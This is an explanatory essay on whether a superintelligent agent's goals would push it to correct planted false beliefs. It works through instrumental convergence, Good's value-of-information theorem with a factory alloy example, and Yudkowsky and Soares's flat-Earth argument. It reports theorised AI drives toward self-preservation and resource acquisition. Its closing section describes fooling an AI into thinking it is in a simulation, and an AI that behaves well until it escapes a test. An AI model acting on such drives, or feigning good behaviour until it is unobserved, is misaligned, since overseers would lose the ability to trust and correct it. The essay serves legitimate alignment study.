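# Would a superintelligent agent's goals push it toward an accurate picture of the world?

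## What the question asks

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Philosophers and AI researchers often include gaining information among these means. If they are right, an AI system far more capable than any human would have reason to find and correct its own false beliefs, including those it picked up in training, almost regardless of its goals.

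Suppose a company builds an AI agent around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. That text included handbooks, suppliers' catalogues and forum posts about a certain alloy. According to nearly all of these sources, the alloy is safe at high heat. In fact, a loaded beam of it sags after some months beside a furnace. The mistake may have begun with one careless measurement that later handbooks copied, or somebody may have forged the documents. The company puts the agent in charge of a factory and tells it to make as many machine parts as it can. The agent must choose a metal for the beams that hold up the furnace. The alloy is cheap and, as far as the agent has learned, safe. The agent could also test a loaded sample in an oven before choosing.

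### Goals and the convergence thesis

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses "artificial agent" to mean roughly an AI system that has goals in the world and beliefs about it, and that acts on those beliefs. A language model can serve as the core of such an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

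A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because that helps to achieve a final goal. For the factory agent, making parts is the final goal and keeping the furnace upright is an instrumental one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and concludes that we should not assume a superintelligence will have scientific curiosity. A machine that does not value truth for its own sake will pursue it only as far as that helps to achieve its final goal.

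Bostrom offers the instrumental convergence thesis as a way to predict something about a machine whose final goal nobody knows. He calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values. His candidates are self-preservation, protection of the agent's present final goals, cognitive enhancement (where he also places information), better technology, and resources.

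The thesis describes a default, with exceptions, and it does not require agents to value each convergent means for its own sake. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on a forum where much of this debate took place, illustrates the point with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, which does not mean they enjoy buying tickets. An agent may likewise seek information only because it helps with other goals, in which case it will stop when the information no longer helps.

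### Beliefs, credences and planted falsehoods

An agent's world model is everything in the agent that it uses to predict how the world will respond to its actions. The model is accurate to the degree that those predictions are right. The factory agent's world model, for example, includes anything that leads it to expect the beams to stand, even if that isn't stored as a list of sentences.

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a statement, and a prior is the set of credences it has before seeing new evidence. Training gave the factory agent a prior in which the statement "this alloy is safe at high heat" has a credence close to 1. The statement is a planted falsehood, meaning a false statement that an agent came to believe through its training data, whether or not anyone intended it.

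Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether a language model has credences in any serious sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a modest version of the idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and some for a decision. They then used one group of answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions put the held-out answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

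That is evidence that attributing credences to a strong model helps an observer predict what it will do, at least for questions with two possible answers. It does not establish what is happening inside the model. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief can shift meaningfully while it reasons, so the factory agent might hold a different credence about the alloy after an hour of deliberation than it did at the start.

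A superintelligent agent is one that far exceeds any human at prediction and at choosing means to its goals. An agent with a wildly inaccurate picture of the world could not predict that well, so the definition already guarantees some accuracy. But Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain, and a false belief about one alloy does not contradict the definition. The question is more interesting for particular false beliefs, and for agents that are still on their way to superintelligence.

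### How a language model acquires beliefs from text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to pieces of text approximate those in a large collection. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that any such collection contains errors and half-truths. Pretraining rewards the model for matching what people wrote, and the text has no labels showing which sentences are true. Matching the text usually also means matching the truth, because people write many true things. But if nearly every handbook wrongly calls the alloy safe, the best prediction is that the next handbook will call it safe too.

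Older work on language models documented the effect. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tested how far models repeat human falsehoods, predicted that models would do badly for this reason, and the models did. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), one misconception that models repeated was that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis.

A model trained on clean text would still make errors, but from a different source. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that has read that Leila owns a car and Max owns a cat, and so may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. Any model that generates text can also sort statements into valid and invalid, by counting as valid whatever it gives more than a certain probability. Its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of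 sorting mistakes, less some corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, sorting mistakes are unavoidable. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. These errors come from missing information, whereas the alloy error is a correct copy of a wrong source, which more text of the same sort would entrench.

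Still, a language model may do more than imitate. A model that has something right about how metals behave can more easily predict accident reports, physics textbooks and maintenance logs. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) start from the finding that researchers can tell from a model's internal states whether a statement is true, although nobody gave the model truth labels. They propose that models learn to distinguish truthful kinds of writer from unreliable ones. In support, they report that further training on one set of facts made a model more truthful on unrelated topics. But this mechanism can help only where reliable and unreliable writers disagree, so it would not help in the factory story, where the respectable handbooks repeat the mistake too.

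Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training on human or AI feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in what models write. Somebody already knew that those were errors, but the company that owns the factory doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a superintelligent agent would see the world accurately may have any of three claims in mind:

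(a) Training tends to produce accurate world models.

(b) A goal-directed agent has reason to improve its world model.

(c) An agent that tries to improve its world model will succeed.

Claim (a) concerns the process that makes the agent, and it could be true of a system with no goals. It also describes a tendency, so a single error about an alloy does not refute it. Training might instil a habit of looking for information, much as natural selection gave humans curiosity. LessWrong contrasts that with a machine that wants only paperclips, which would work out case by case whether learning a fact was likely to lead to more of them. Claim (b) is about this second kind of reason for seeking information, which comes from the agent's goals.

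Even so, (b) is ambiguous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis joins two statements: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue them. The second can be false even if the first is true, because agents have more than one goal. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks to get it. He is writing about the pursuit of power, where the competing considerations are grave. In the factory, milder ones would be enough to stop the agent from running tests. It may also value keeping the production line moving, or obeying a manager who has forbidden them.

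What would help the agent may also differ from what it thinks would help. An engineer who knew the truth about the alloy would urge the agent to test it, but the agent, nearly certain that the alloy is safe, may regard the test as a waste of oven time. Even an agent with doubts might not settle them, since it could buy a steel that everyone agrees is safe. The furnace would then stand, but the agent would still hold its false belief. An example on LessWrong shows more generally why an agent might not choose a means that is better than doing nothing: a traveller could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket but can also get one for $400.

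Claim (c) is about results. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), David Krueger suspects that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational but may run into limits they cannot get past by improving themselves. He is writing about rationality in general, but the same could be true of beliefs, because an agent checks its beliefs with the methods and assumptions it already has.

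Small changes to the factory story show how the claims differ. In the original version, training has left the agent with a false belief, so (a) fails on this point. The agent has reason to check the belief because a collapsed furnace would stop production, so (b) holds. If the agent orders the test, the sample sags and the agent changes its mind and orders steel, so (c) holds too.

Now suppose the laboratory heats the sample for only a week, but the sagging takes months to appear. The agent has the same reason to look, and it does look, but the sample passes, so the agent becomes more confident of the falsehood. Here (b) is true and (c) is false.

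In another version, the factory makes shelving and never heats anything. A nearby laboratory could settle the matter in an afternoon, so an agent that tried to find out would succeed. But the agent gains nothing by trying, because correcting its false belief would not change any choice it will ever make. On this point (c) is true and (b) is false.

Or suppose that the training text also contained thousands of furnace maintenance logs, from which the model learned that the alloy sags, and that the company uses the model only to complete text and never builds an agent. The model is accurate about the alloy, as we would expect if (a) is true, but it has no goal that would give it a reason to improve its world model. If the company did build an agent but gave it no laboratory, sensors or way to consult anyone, (a) could hold while (c) failed, because the agent might know a great deal about metals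 and still be unable to correct its remaining mistakes.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and support for one can easily be mistaken for support for another. A theorem about the value of information to a rational decision-maker bears on (b) but doesn't show whether the agent's tests are any good. Evidence that false documents have little effect on language models during training would bear on (a), but would leave open what an agent wants to know when it is running a factory.

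### Four views and where they part

On one view, better information serves almost any goal because an agent that knows more can make better choices. Bostrom holds this view about many kinds of information, with qualifications. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a bolder view in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a sufficiently capable mind will not keep a planted falsehood, since the abilities that make it good at prediction will also expose the error. A more modest view is that most goals need only part of the truth, so an agent will correct only the errors that affect its choices. Some writers hold that certain agents do better with ignorance or false signals, for instance because they prefer not to know something, because others would treat them worse if they knew it, or because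 their goal concerns a gauge's reading rather than what the gauge measures.

These views overlap, and someone could accept the first view for most agents and the last for a few. They differ most on three points. One is how accurate an agent's world model must be for the agent to be competent. An agent might run the factory superbly for years while being wrong about the alloy, or that error might spread into everything it believes about metals and heat. Another is whether a false belief can prevent its own correction, as it would if the agent didn't order the test because it was confident about the alloy. The third is how false training data affects language models, which researchers can study directly by training a model on documents that assert a falsehood and then asking it questions.

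## The view that better information serves almost any goal

A machine that counts sand and a machine that makes metal parts have different goals, but each will probably make better choices if it knows more. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom based a prediction about advanced AI on this observation. A theorem from decision theory supports their prediction, and working through it also shows when an agent with a false belief has hardly any reason to check it.

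### Drives toward self-knowledge and rational choice

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", which are tendencies that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we would not normally say that they have a drive to do so.

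One of these drives is toward self-knowledge. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, explains it with a robot that can rewrite its own software and whose only goal is to play chess. A change that lets it learn faster will improve its play for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for such changes. But a careless change might slightly alter its goals, and from then on it would work toward something other than chess. Because both effects would last, the robot has reason to build a careful model of itself before it changes anything.

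Omohundro also expects a drive toward rational choice. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never end up better off. An opponent who notices a flaw like this can exploit it, for instance by offering a set of bets that look attractive one at a time but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics about how to avoid such losses. The agent must behave as if it gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. It must choose the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the agent's credences, and revise those credences by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the flaws they have found, whereas a self-improving system can search its own design for flaws that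 nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

None of this makes the agent's beliefs true. If the factory agent has a credence of 0.999 that the alloy is safe at high heat and 0.001 that it is not, its credences are coherent, and no bookmaker can devise bets that guarantee it a loss. But if the alloy is unsafe, a bookmaker who knows about metals could still win money from the agent.

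Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, comes closer to the question of false beliefs when he discusses the world outside the agent. He predicts that systems will want to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. To protect themselves, they will also want to detect deception and resist manipulation. Someone who forged the documents about the alloy would be the sort of manipulator he has in mind. If the error came from a careless measurement, detecting deception wouldn't help, but better sensors would.

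Critics have questioned whether AI systems would become rational in the sense of maximising expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, accepts that an agent which does not maximise expected utility can be exploited in certain circumstances, but says it does not follow directly that the agent will be driven to change. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the same step from possible losses to a prediction about how advanced AI will behave. Tarsney says he is sceptical of this step, although he uses expected utility as a working assumption.

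Omohundro accepts that no real system could be fully rational. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a formula for the ideal choice, in which an agent considers every sequence of actions and sensory inputs up to some final moment. With ten possible inputs, ten possible actions and ten moments of choice, a straightforward calculation would take on the order of 10^21 steps. He therefore expects systems to do as well as their computing resources allow. As those resources grow, he expects designs to progress from fixed responses through simple learning and memory to deliberation, and eventually toward full rationality. If he is right, a theorem about ideally rational agents should describe more capable systems better than less capable ones.

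### Bostrom on information and cognitive enhancement

Bostrom's argument is shorter and does not depend on exploitation. Greater rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its final goals, so many types of agent will want to become more rational and intelligent. He adds that "for similar reasons, agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He writes "many" because some information takes more resources to acquire than it is worth or has no bearing on anything the agent will decide.

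He also expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them. This narrows the gap between what would be useful to an agent and what it thinks would be. It is less clear how far it narrows the gap for a particular false belief, since an intelligent agent reasons from the credences it has.

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about an agent that has fairly unbounded final goals, so that it always prefers more of whatever it values, and that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and be able to shape the future of life from Earth, and all the cosmic resources within reach, to suit its preferences. A modest improvement in its thinking could determine whether it gets that chance and how well it uses what it acquires. Bostrom concludes that, at least in this case, a rational agent would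 place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. The same would apply to information that might affect whether the agent gains this advantage or what it does afterward. For example, a fact about one alloy might be that valuable if the agent was about to build a great deal out of it.

Tarsney's formal work supports a similar conclusion. He counts information and cognitive enhancement as forms of power, and he finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For other agents, he proves that we can't use a convergent goal to rank every pair of options without knowing something about the agent's final goals. So we may not be able to tell whether an agent would prefer a laboratory or a second furnace until we know its goals.

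Later statements of the convergence thesis often don't list information among the things agents would pursue. Of the versions Thorstad collects, one by Adam Bales and colleagues lists acquiring resources, self-improvement and resisting shutdown, and one by Richard Ngo and Bales lists survival, resources and technology. These statements are mainly about whether AI systems would take power from people. Thorstad separates the claim that many agents would pursue certain things from the much stronger claim that they would do so to a degree that could permanently disempower humanity. An agent that puts a metal sample in an oven is evidence only for the weaker claim.

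### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024) retells his example of a horse called Eclipse in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different probability relative to that fact and many others about the race. According to the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct for its own body of evidence, yet everybody would rather bet using the one based on more evidence.

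The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that if gathering evidence uses no resources, a rational agent expects to do at least as well by examining the evidence before choosing as by choosing immediately.

The factory illustrates the proof. Suppose the company has already built the furnace on beams of the doubtful alloy, and the agent has to decide how hot to run it. High heat yields more parts, so it is worth 100 if the alloy holds, but it is worth -300 if the beams sag and the furnace collapses. Low heat is safe in either case and is worth 40. The agent is 90% confident that the alloy will hold.

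If the agent chooses without testing the alloy, high heat has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 - 0.1 × 300 = 60. This is more than the 40 it would get from low heat, so it chooses high heat. Now suppose the agent can first run a free test that always reveals the truth. If the test shows that the alloy holds, the agent will choose high heat and get 100. If the test shows that the alloy fails, it will choose low heat and get 40. Before seeing the result, the agent therefore expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, so the test is worth 94 - 60 = 34.

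The same sums can go into a table, where each entry is the probability of a test result multiplied by the payoff of an act given that result.

| | The alloy holds | The alloy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High heat | 90 | -30 | 60 |
| Low heat | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Best entry in each column | 90 | 4 | 94 |

An agent that chooses at once has to pick one row and accept everything in it. If it looks first, it can take the best entry from each column. Good's proof generalises this to any number of acts and results:

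1. For each act *a* and each possible result *e*, let *g(a, e)* be the probability of *e* multiplied by the expected utility of *a* once the agent has learned *e*. These are the entries in the table.
2. Without looking, the expected utility of an act is the total of its row, Σₑ *g(a, e)*. This holds because the agent's present credences are the average of the credences it might have after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Call the act with the best total *b*.
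3. If the agent looks first and learns *e*, it picks the act with the highest expected utility given *e*. This is the act with the largest entry in that column, since every entry in the column contains the same factor, the probability of *e*. The expected utility of looking first is therefore Σₑ maxₐ *g(a, e)*.
4. In each column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for *b*, so maxₐ *g(a, e)* ≥ *g(b, e)*.
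5. Adding up the columns gives Σₑ maxₐ *g(a, e)* ≥ Σₑ *g(b, e)*. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

The two sides are equal only if *b* would remain a best act after every result to which the agent gives a nonzero probability. Otherwise, the agent expects to gain by looking.

Others had found versions of the result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched one in the 1920s in a note he never published, and L. J. Savage proved one in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

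The utilities in the proof can measure anything, including metal parts, grains of sand and decimals of pi, so the theorem supports a thesis about agents with very different goals. Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome. We can do the same for a free and conclusive test of the alloy. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the alloy will hold and has two options, each with a different outcome depending on whether it does. For half of all random goals, the better option will depend on the alloy, so the test will have positive value. With ten options, the proportion rises to nine in ten. The test makes no difference to the remaining goals. But this calculation overstates how often information is useful, because it assumes that the alloy affects the outcome of every option, and hardly anything a sand-counting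 machine might do depends on an alloy.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) argues that extra resources are never detrimental, since they can only widen an agent's choice of actions. The agent in the paper's model will therefore take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Free information is similar in that it never narrows an agent's choices, because the agent can read a test result and then do what it would have done anyway. But the model gives no direct support for seeking information, because it contains no chance or uncertainty and the agent always takes the best available strategy.

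Good extended his conclusion to evidence an agent already has. He compared such evidence to a written record and pointed out that consulting a record is itself an observation. A language model may have read furnace logs that conflict with the handbooks without comparing the two. If searching its memory takes practically no resources, an agent has the same kind of reason to search it as to test a sample.

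### What the theorem requires

Among other conditions, Good's theorem requires that gathering the evidence have no downside for the agent, including delay or oven time. If the test does have a downside, the agent in the example should still run it as long as the loss is below 34 in the same units.

The agent must also choose by expected utility. An agent that doesn't do this in other areas might still do it when choosing between two furnace settings. The doubts about Omohundro's argument therefore matter less for a single choice like this than for a prediction about every decision an agent makes.

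The agent must update its beliefs by conditioning, which means that its new credence in a statement after learning a result must equal its earlier credence in that statement given that result. Suppose the test of the alloy gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, whether the alloy is good or bad. The agent starts with a credence of 0.9 that the alloy will hold, but the sample sags, which indicates a bad alloy. The chance of a good alloy and a misleading test was 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance of a bad alloy and a correct test was 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The agent's credence that the alloy will hold should therefore fall to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32, and it should choose low heat. The value of this imperfect test is 29.6, not far below the 34 of a perfect one.

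Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the agent must also be sure that it will update and choose in this way. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in the prisoner's brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment.

Finally, learning must not change anything else that matters to the choice. Skyrms cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Overheating the actual beams to test the alloy would repeat his mistake, which can be avoided by testing a spare piece.

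Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the result for agents whose evidence leaves them uncertain even about what they observed, as when someone glimpses a gauge in poor light. Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when an agent gains a new insight just by thinking, without any outside evidence, if the agent trusts the process. Roughly, this means that if the agent supposes it will end up with a credence of 0.3 in some statement, then on that supposition it should already give the statement 0.3. An hour of thinking about the alloy could therefore be valuable for the same reason as an hour in the laboratory. The conclusion can fail where the conditions do not hold, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" as a general statement.

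### The motive to check depends on doubt

Every probability in the proof is one of the agent's own credences. In the perfect test example, let *p* be the agent's credence that the alloy will hold. High heat has an expected payoff of 100*p* - 300(1 - *p*), which is greater than 40 when *p* is above 0.85. In that range, the agent would run the furnace hot without a test. A test would change its choice only if the alloy turned out to be bad, in which case the agent would get 40 instead of -300, a gain of 340. The test is therefore worth 340 × (1 - *p*).

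| Credence that the alloy holds | Expected payoff without the test | Expected payoff with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 91 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 94 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 99.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 99.94 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at 0.85, where the agent is indifferent between the two settings. Below that point, the agent would choose low heat without the test, so the test could help only by showing that high heat is safe. Above it, the test's value falls steadily as the agent becomes more confident, and reaches zero at complete certainty.

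Because the alloy does in fact fail, the test is worth 340 to the factory, whatever the agent believes. But with a credence of 0.999 that the alloy is sound, the agent values the test at only 0.34. An agent with a credence of 0.9 is less badly mistaken, yet has a hundred times as much reason to test. If a second factory used an alloy that really was sound, and its agent also had a credence of 0.999, that agent would have the same motive to test as the first. How wrong a belief is affects the calculation only through whatever doubts the agent already has.

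With an imperfect test, an agent can lose its motive to test before it reaches certainty. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 that the alloy is good, and the test is right 95 percent of the time. If the sample sags, the agent's credence falls only to about 0.98, because it considers a misleading test much more likely than a bad alloy. It would still run the furnace hot, so one such test is worth nothing to it. Several independent tests might be worth running if they used few enough resources, since repeated sagging would be harder to put down to chance.

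The value an agent places on a test also depends on its beliefs about the test. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 that the alloy will hold and wrongly thinks a week in the oven will settle the question. It will value the week-long test at 34, even though the sagging takes months to appear and the test cannot reveal it. The theorem describes the gain the agent expects, which may be too high if the agent is wrong about its instruments.

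The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson distinguished expected from actual gains in 1931. As Torsell reconstructs her work, she considered a person who makes a series of bets on the same kind of event, sometimes with more information and sometimes with less. In one argument, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and showed that the better-informed bettor would actually win at least as much. In the other, she dropped that assumption and could show only that the bettor's expected winnings would be at least as large. An agent with a planted falsehood has a credence that does not match the facts, so only her weaker conclusion applies. The agent will not expect to lose by getting more information, but the gain it expects may have little relation to the gain it would actually get.

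### What makes checking worth more

Even a small doubt can be a strong reason to check if enough depends on it. If all the payoffs in the factory were a thousand times larger, the test would be worth 340 to the agent even at a credence of 0.999. The stakes could be much larger still in Bostrom's special case, because an agent that might control most of the resources within reach could lose an enormous amount from a single mistake.

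Repeated use of a belief has a similar effect. Suppose the company plans a thousand furnaces on beams of the same alloy, and one test could settle the question for all of them. At a credence of 0.999, the agent should value the test at 1000 × 0.34, again 340. The gain would be smaller if the company ran one furnace at a time, since the first collapse would reveal the problem and the agent could turn down the heat in the rest. But this alloy sags only after months, and by then all thousand furnaces might be running.

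A long horizon gives an agent more opportunities to use what it learns. Omohundro argues that a system only has to discover and install an efficiency improvement once but benefits from it for the rest of its existence, so the sooner it makes the improvement, the greater the total benefit. The same reasoning applies to correcting a belief that the agent will rely on for decades. An agent that will close the factory next week has less reason to correct its beliefs.

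Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on what the agent must give up to run it. With a credence of 0.999 and a single furnace, the agent should give up at most 0.34 for a perfect test. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which an agent has the apparently modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources. So an agent can have a reason to investigate even a minute doubt when it gives up nothing it cares about by checking.

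These factors would often apply to a superintelligent agent. Its skill at prediction and planning would make people more willing to put it in charge of large projects, and would help it gain control of more on its own. A goal such as making as many parts as possible has no natural end date. Many copies of the same system might rely on the same belief, so one test could serve them all. Better sensors and faster reasoning would reduce the time and resources that many tests need, and some questions might require only a search through data the agent already has. It might also check a source rather than a single statement. If the agent has well-calibrated credences of 0.999 in each of ten thousand statements from metal handbooks, it should expect about ten of them to be false, and checking the measurement methods behind the handbooks could expose several errors at once.

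A superintelligent agent might gain little from better information if it has a short, narrow task or a goal that it can easily satisfy. A more capable agent also gives up more when it spends an hour on tests, because it could use that hour to do something else very well. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its resources among sense organs, memory, computation and other uses until a little more spent on any of them would help its goals equally. Such a system would stop gathering information once other uses of the same resources helped more.

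High stakes also cannot fully make up for a lack of doubt. If the agent's credence that the alloy will hold is 0.999999, a perfect test is worth only 0.34 even with a thousand furnaces. If its credence is exactly 1, the test is worth nothing, however many furnaces the company builds.

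## The view that a capable mind will not keep a planted falsehood

An agent that is nearly certain of a falsehood has little reason to spend resources testing it, but it may come across evidence against it while doing something else. In the online resources to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would happen to any sufficiently capable AI.

### The flat-Earth argument

Suppose a developer tries to make an AI believe the Earth is flat by training it to talk like flat-Earth believers, using text in which only they discuss the planet's shape. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might produce a version of ChatGPT that genuinely believes the world is flat, but they do not expect the belief to survive as the AI gets better at thinking and making predictions.

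One reason is that the Earth's shape affects many other things, including how distant ships look on the horizon and how shadows fall. More than two thousand years ago, Eratosthenes used shadows to estimate the Earth's circumference. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun was directly over Syene in southern Egypt, but about 7.2 degrees from vertical in Alexandria, about 800 kilometres to the north. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, the circumference must be about 50 × 800 = 40,000 kilometres.

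A flat-Earth believer could explain the same shadows with a small sun hanging about 6,300 kilometres above Syene. But a sun that close would look much smaller in the evening than at noon, and it would never set. Yudkowsky described this pattern in an earlier essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, from the online collection Read the Sequences. His example is creationists, who first deny particular facts about living things, then general laws, and finally the rules of reasoning that scientists use.

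The other reason is that a capable mind can't look up every answer in a table, where a developer could change one entry and leave the rest alone. Even chess has too many positions for that, so Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, had to calculate most of its moves. People predict the world better than mice partly because they notice when something doesn't fit, think of an explanation and look for a way to test it. For example, they might notice that no flat map can reproduce the distances between a group of cities. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a very capable AI would form its beliefs, but they expect it to have general machinery for doing the same.

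A mind with that machinery would work out the shape of the planet for itself, just as a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would work it out again. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine altering a person's neurons so that the conclusion could never form. A clever person might still notice that the facts were inconsistent and that something kept them from seeing why. If they could also design new minds, they might build one without the block.

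To hide the evidence instead, a developer would have to keep the AI ignorant of trigonometry, shadows, tides and hurricanes, which would make it much less capable. So if the argument is right, the developer can expect either an AI that corrects the error or one that is bad at predicting many other things.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the orbit of Mercury, which differed very slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. This anomaly helped Einstein show that the theory was wrong, and the facts that conflict with a flat Earth are far more obvious. But the correction took decades. Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859, astronomers looked for an unseen planet that might be causing it, and Einstein explained it only in 1915. A superintelligence would presumably be quicker, but the argument includes no estimate of how quick, or of how capable an AI must be before a given falsehood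 becomes unstable.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody could in principle build a mind that predicts the world very well and still believes it is flat. They suppose a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could do it. But they claim that developers are unlikely to manage it with anything like today's tools, which do not let them design an AI's beliefs piece by piece.

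### Correction without a decision to investigate

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to choose to look for evidence, but the flat-Earth argument does not require such a choice. An agent that plans shipping routes has to predict arrival times, and many of its predictions will be wrong if it assumes a flat Earth. It will look for the cause because it wants the ships to arrive on time, even if it has never wondered about the shape of the Earth.

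The same could happen in the factory. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that the alloy is safe, and so sees almost no point in testing it. When the beams begin to sag, a door sticks, a pipe joint leaks and a crane rail goes out of level. The agent is already monitoring the doors, pipes and rails to keep production moving.

Bayes' rule shows how such observations could overcome near-certainty. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

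new odds = old odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × ... × *r*ₙ

Each *r* is the probability of an observation if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. The agent's starting odds that the alloy is unsafe are about one to a million. If each fault is ten times as likely with sagging beams as with sound ones, six faults multiply the odds by a million, making them about even. Two more faults raise the odds to 100 to 1, a credence of about 0.99 that the alloy is unsafe.

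This calculation assumes that the faults are independent of each other once we know whether the beams are sagging. If a settling floor would explain all six, they count for little more than one. The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises that sagging beams could make a door stick. A less capable agent might see only a faulty door and order a new hinge, learning nothing about the alloy. This suggests one reason why a planted falsehood should become less stable as an agent becomes more capable. The agent can work out more of what the falsehood implies, so more of its observations count as evidence.

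If the agent starts with a credence of exactly 1 that the alloy is safe, its odds that the alloy is unsafe are zero, and they stay zero however many times they are multiplied. Some extreme priors could also keep an agent from ever making the observations that would correct it.

The argument can apply to a system whose only goal is accurate prediction, as long as it must predict something the real alloy affects, such as sensor readings. Predicting the next metal handbook would not expose the handbooks' mistake.

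### Making an AI believe it is in a simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares want to discourage plans that rely on fooling an AI. They discuss one in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page in the book's online resources. They say they have heard it from senior people at AI companies. Developers would train an AI in a small simulated world, then release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When they deployed it in the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation. Even if it saw a way to take control from humans, it might hold back in case its real creators were watching.

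*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a forum post that defends a version of the idea, traces it to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and notes that Bostrom later called it "anthropic capture". *The Reverse Basilisk*, another forum post, describes an AI that has learned it is in a simulated test and plans to behave well until it gets out. It raises the question of how the AI, having known only simulations, could tell that the world outside was real. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a "Simulation Theology" as an engineered worldview for AI agents.

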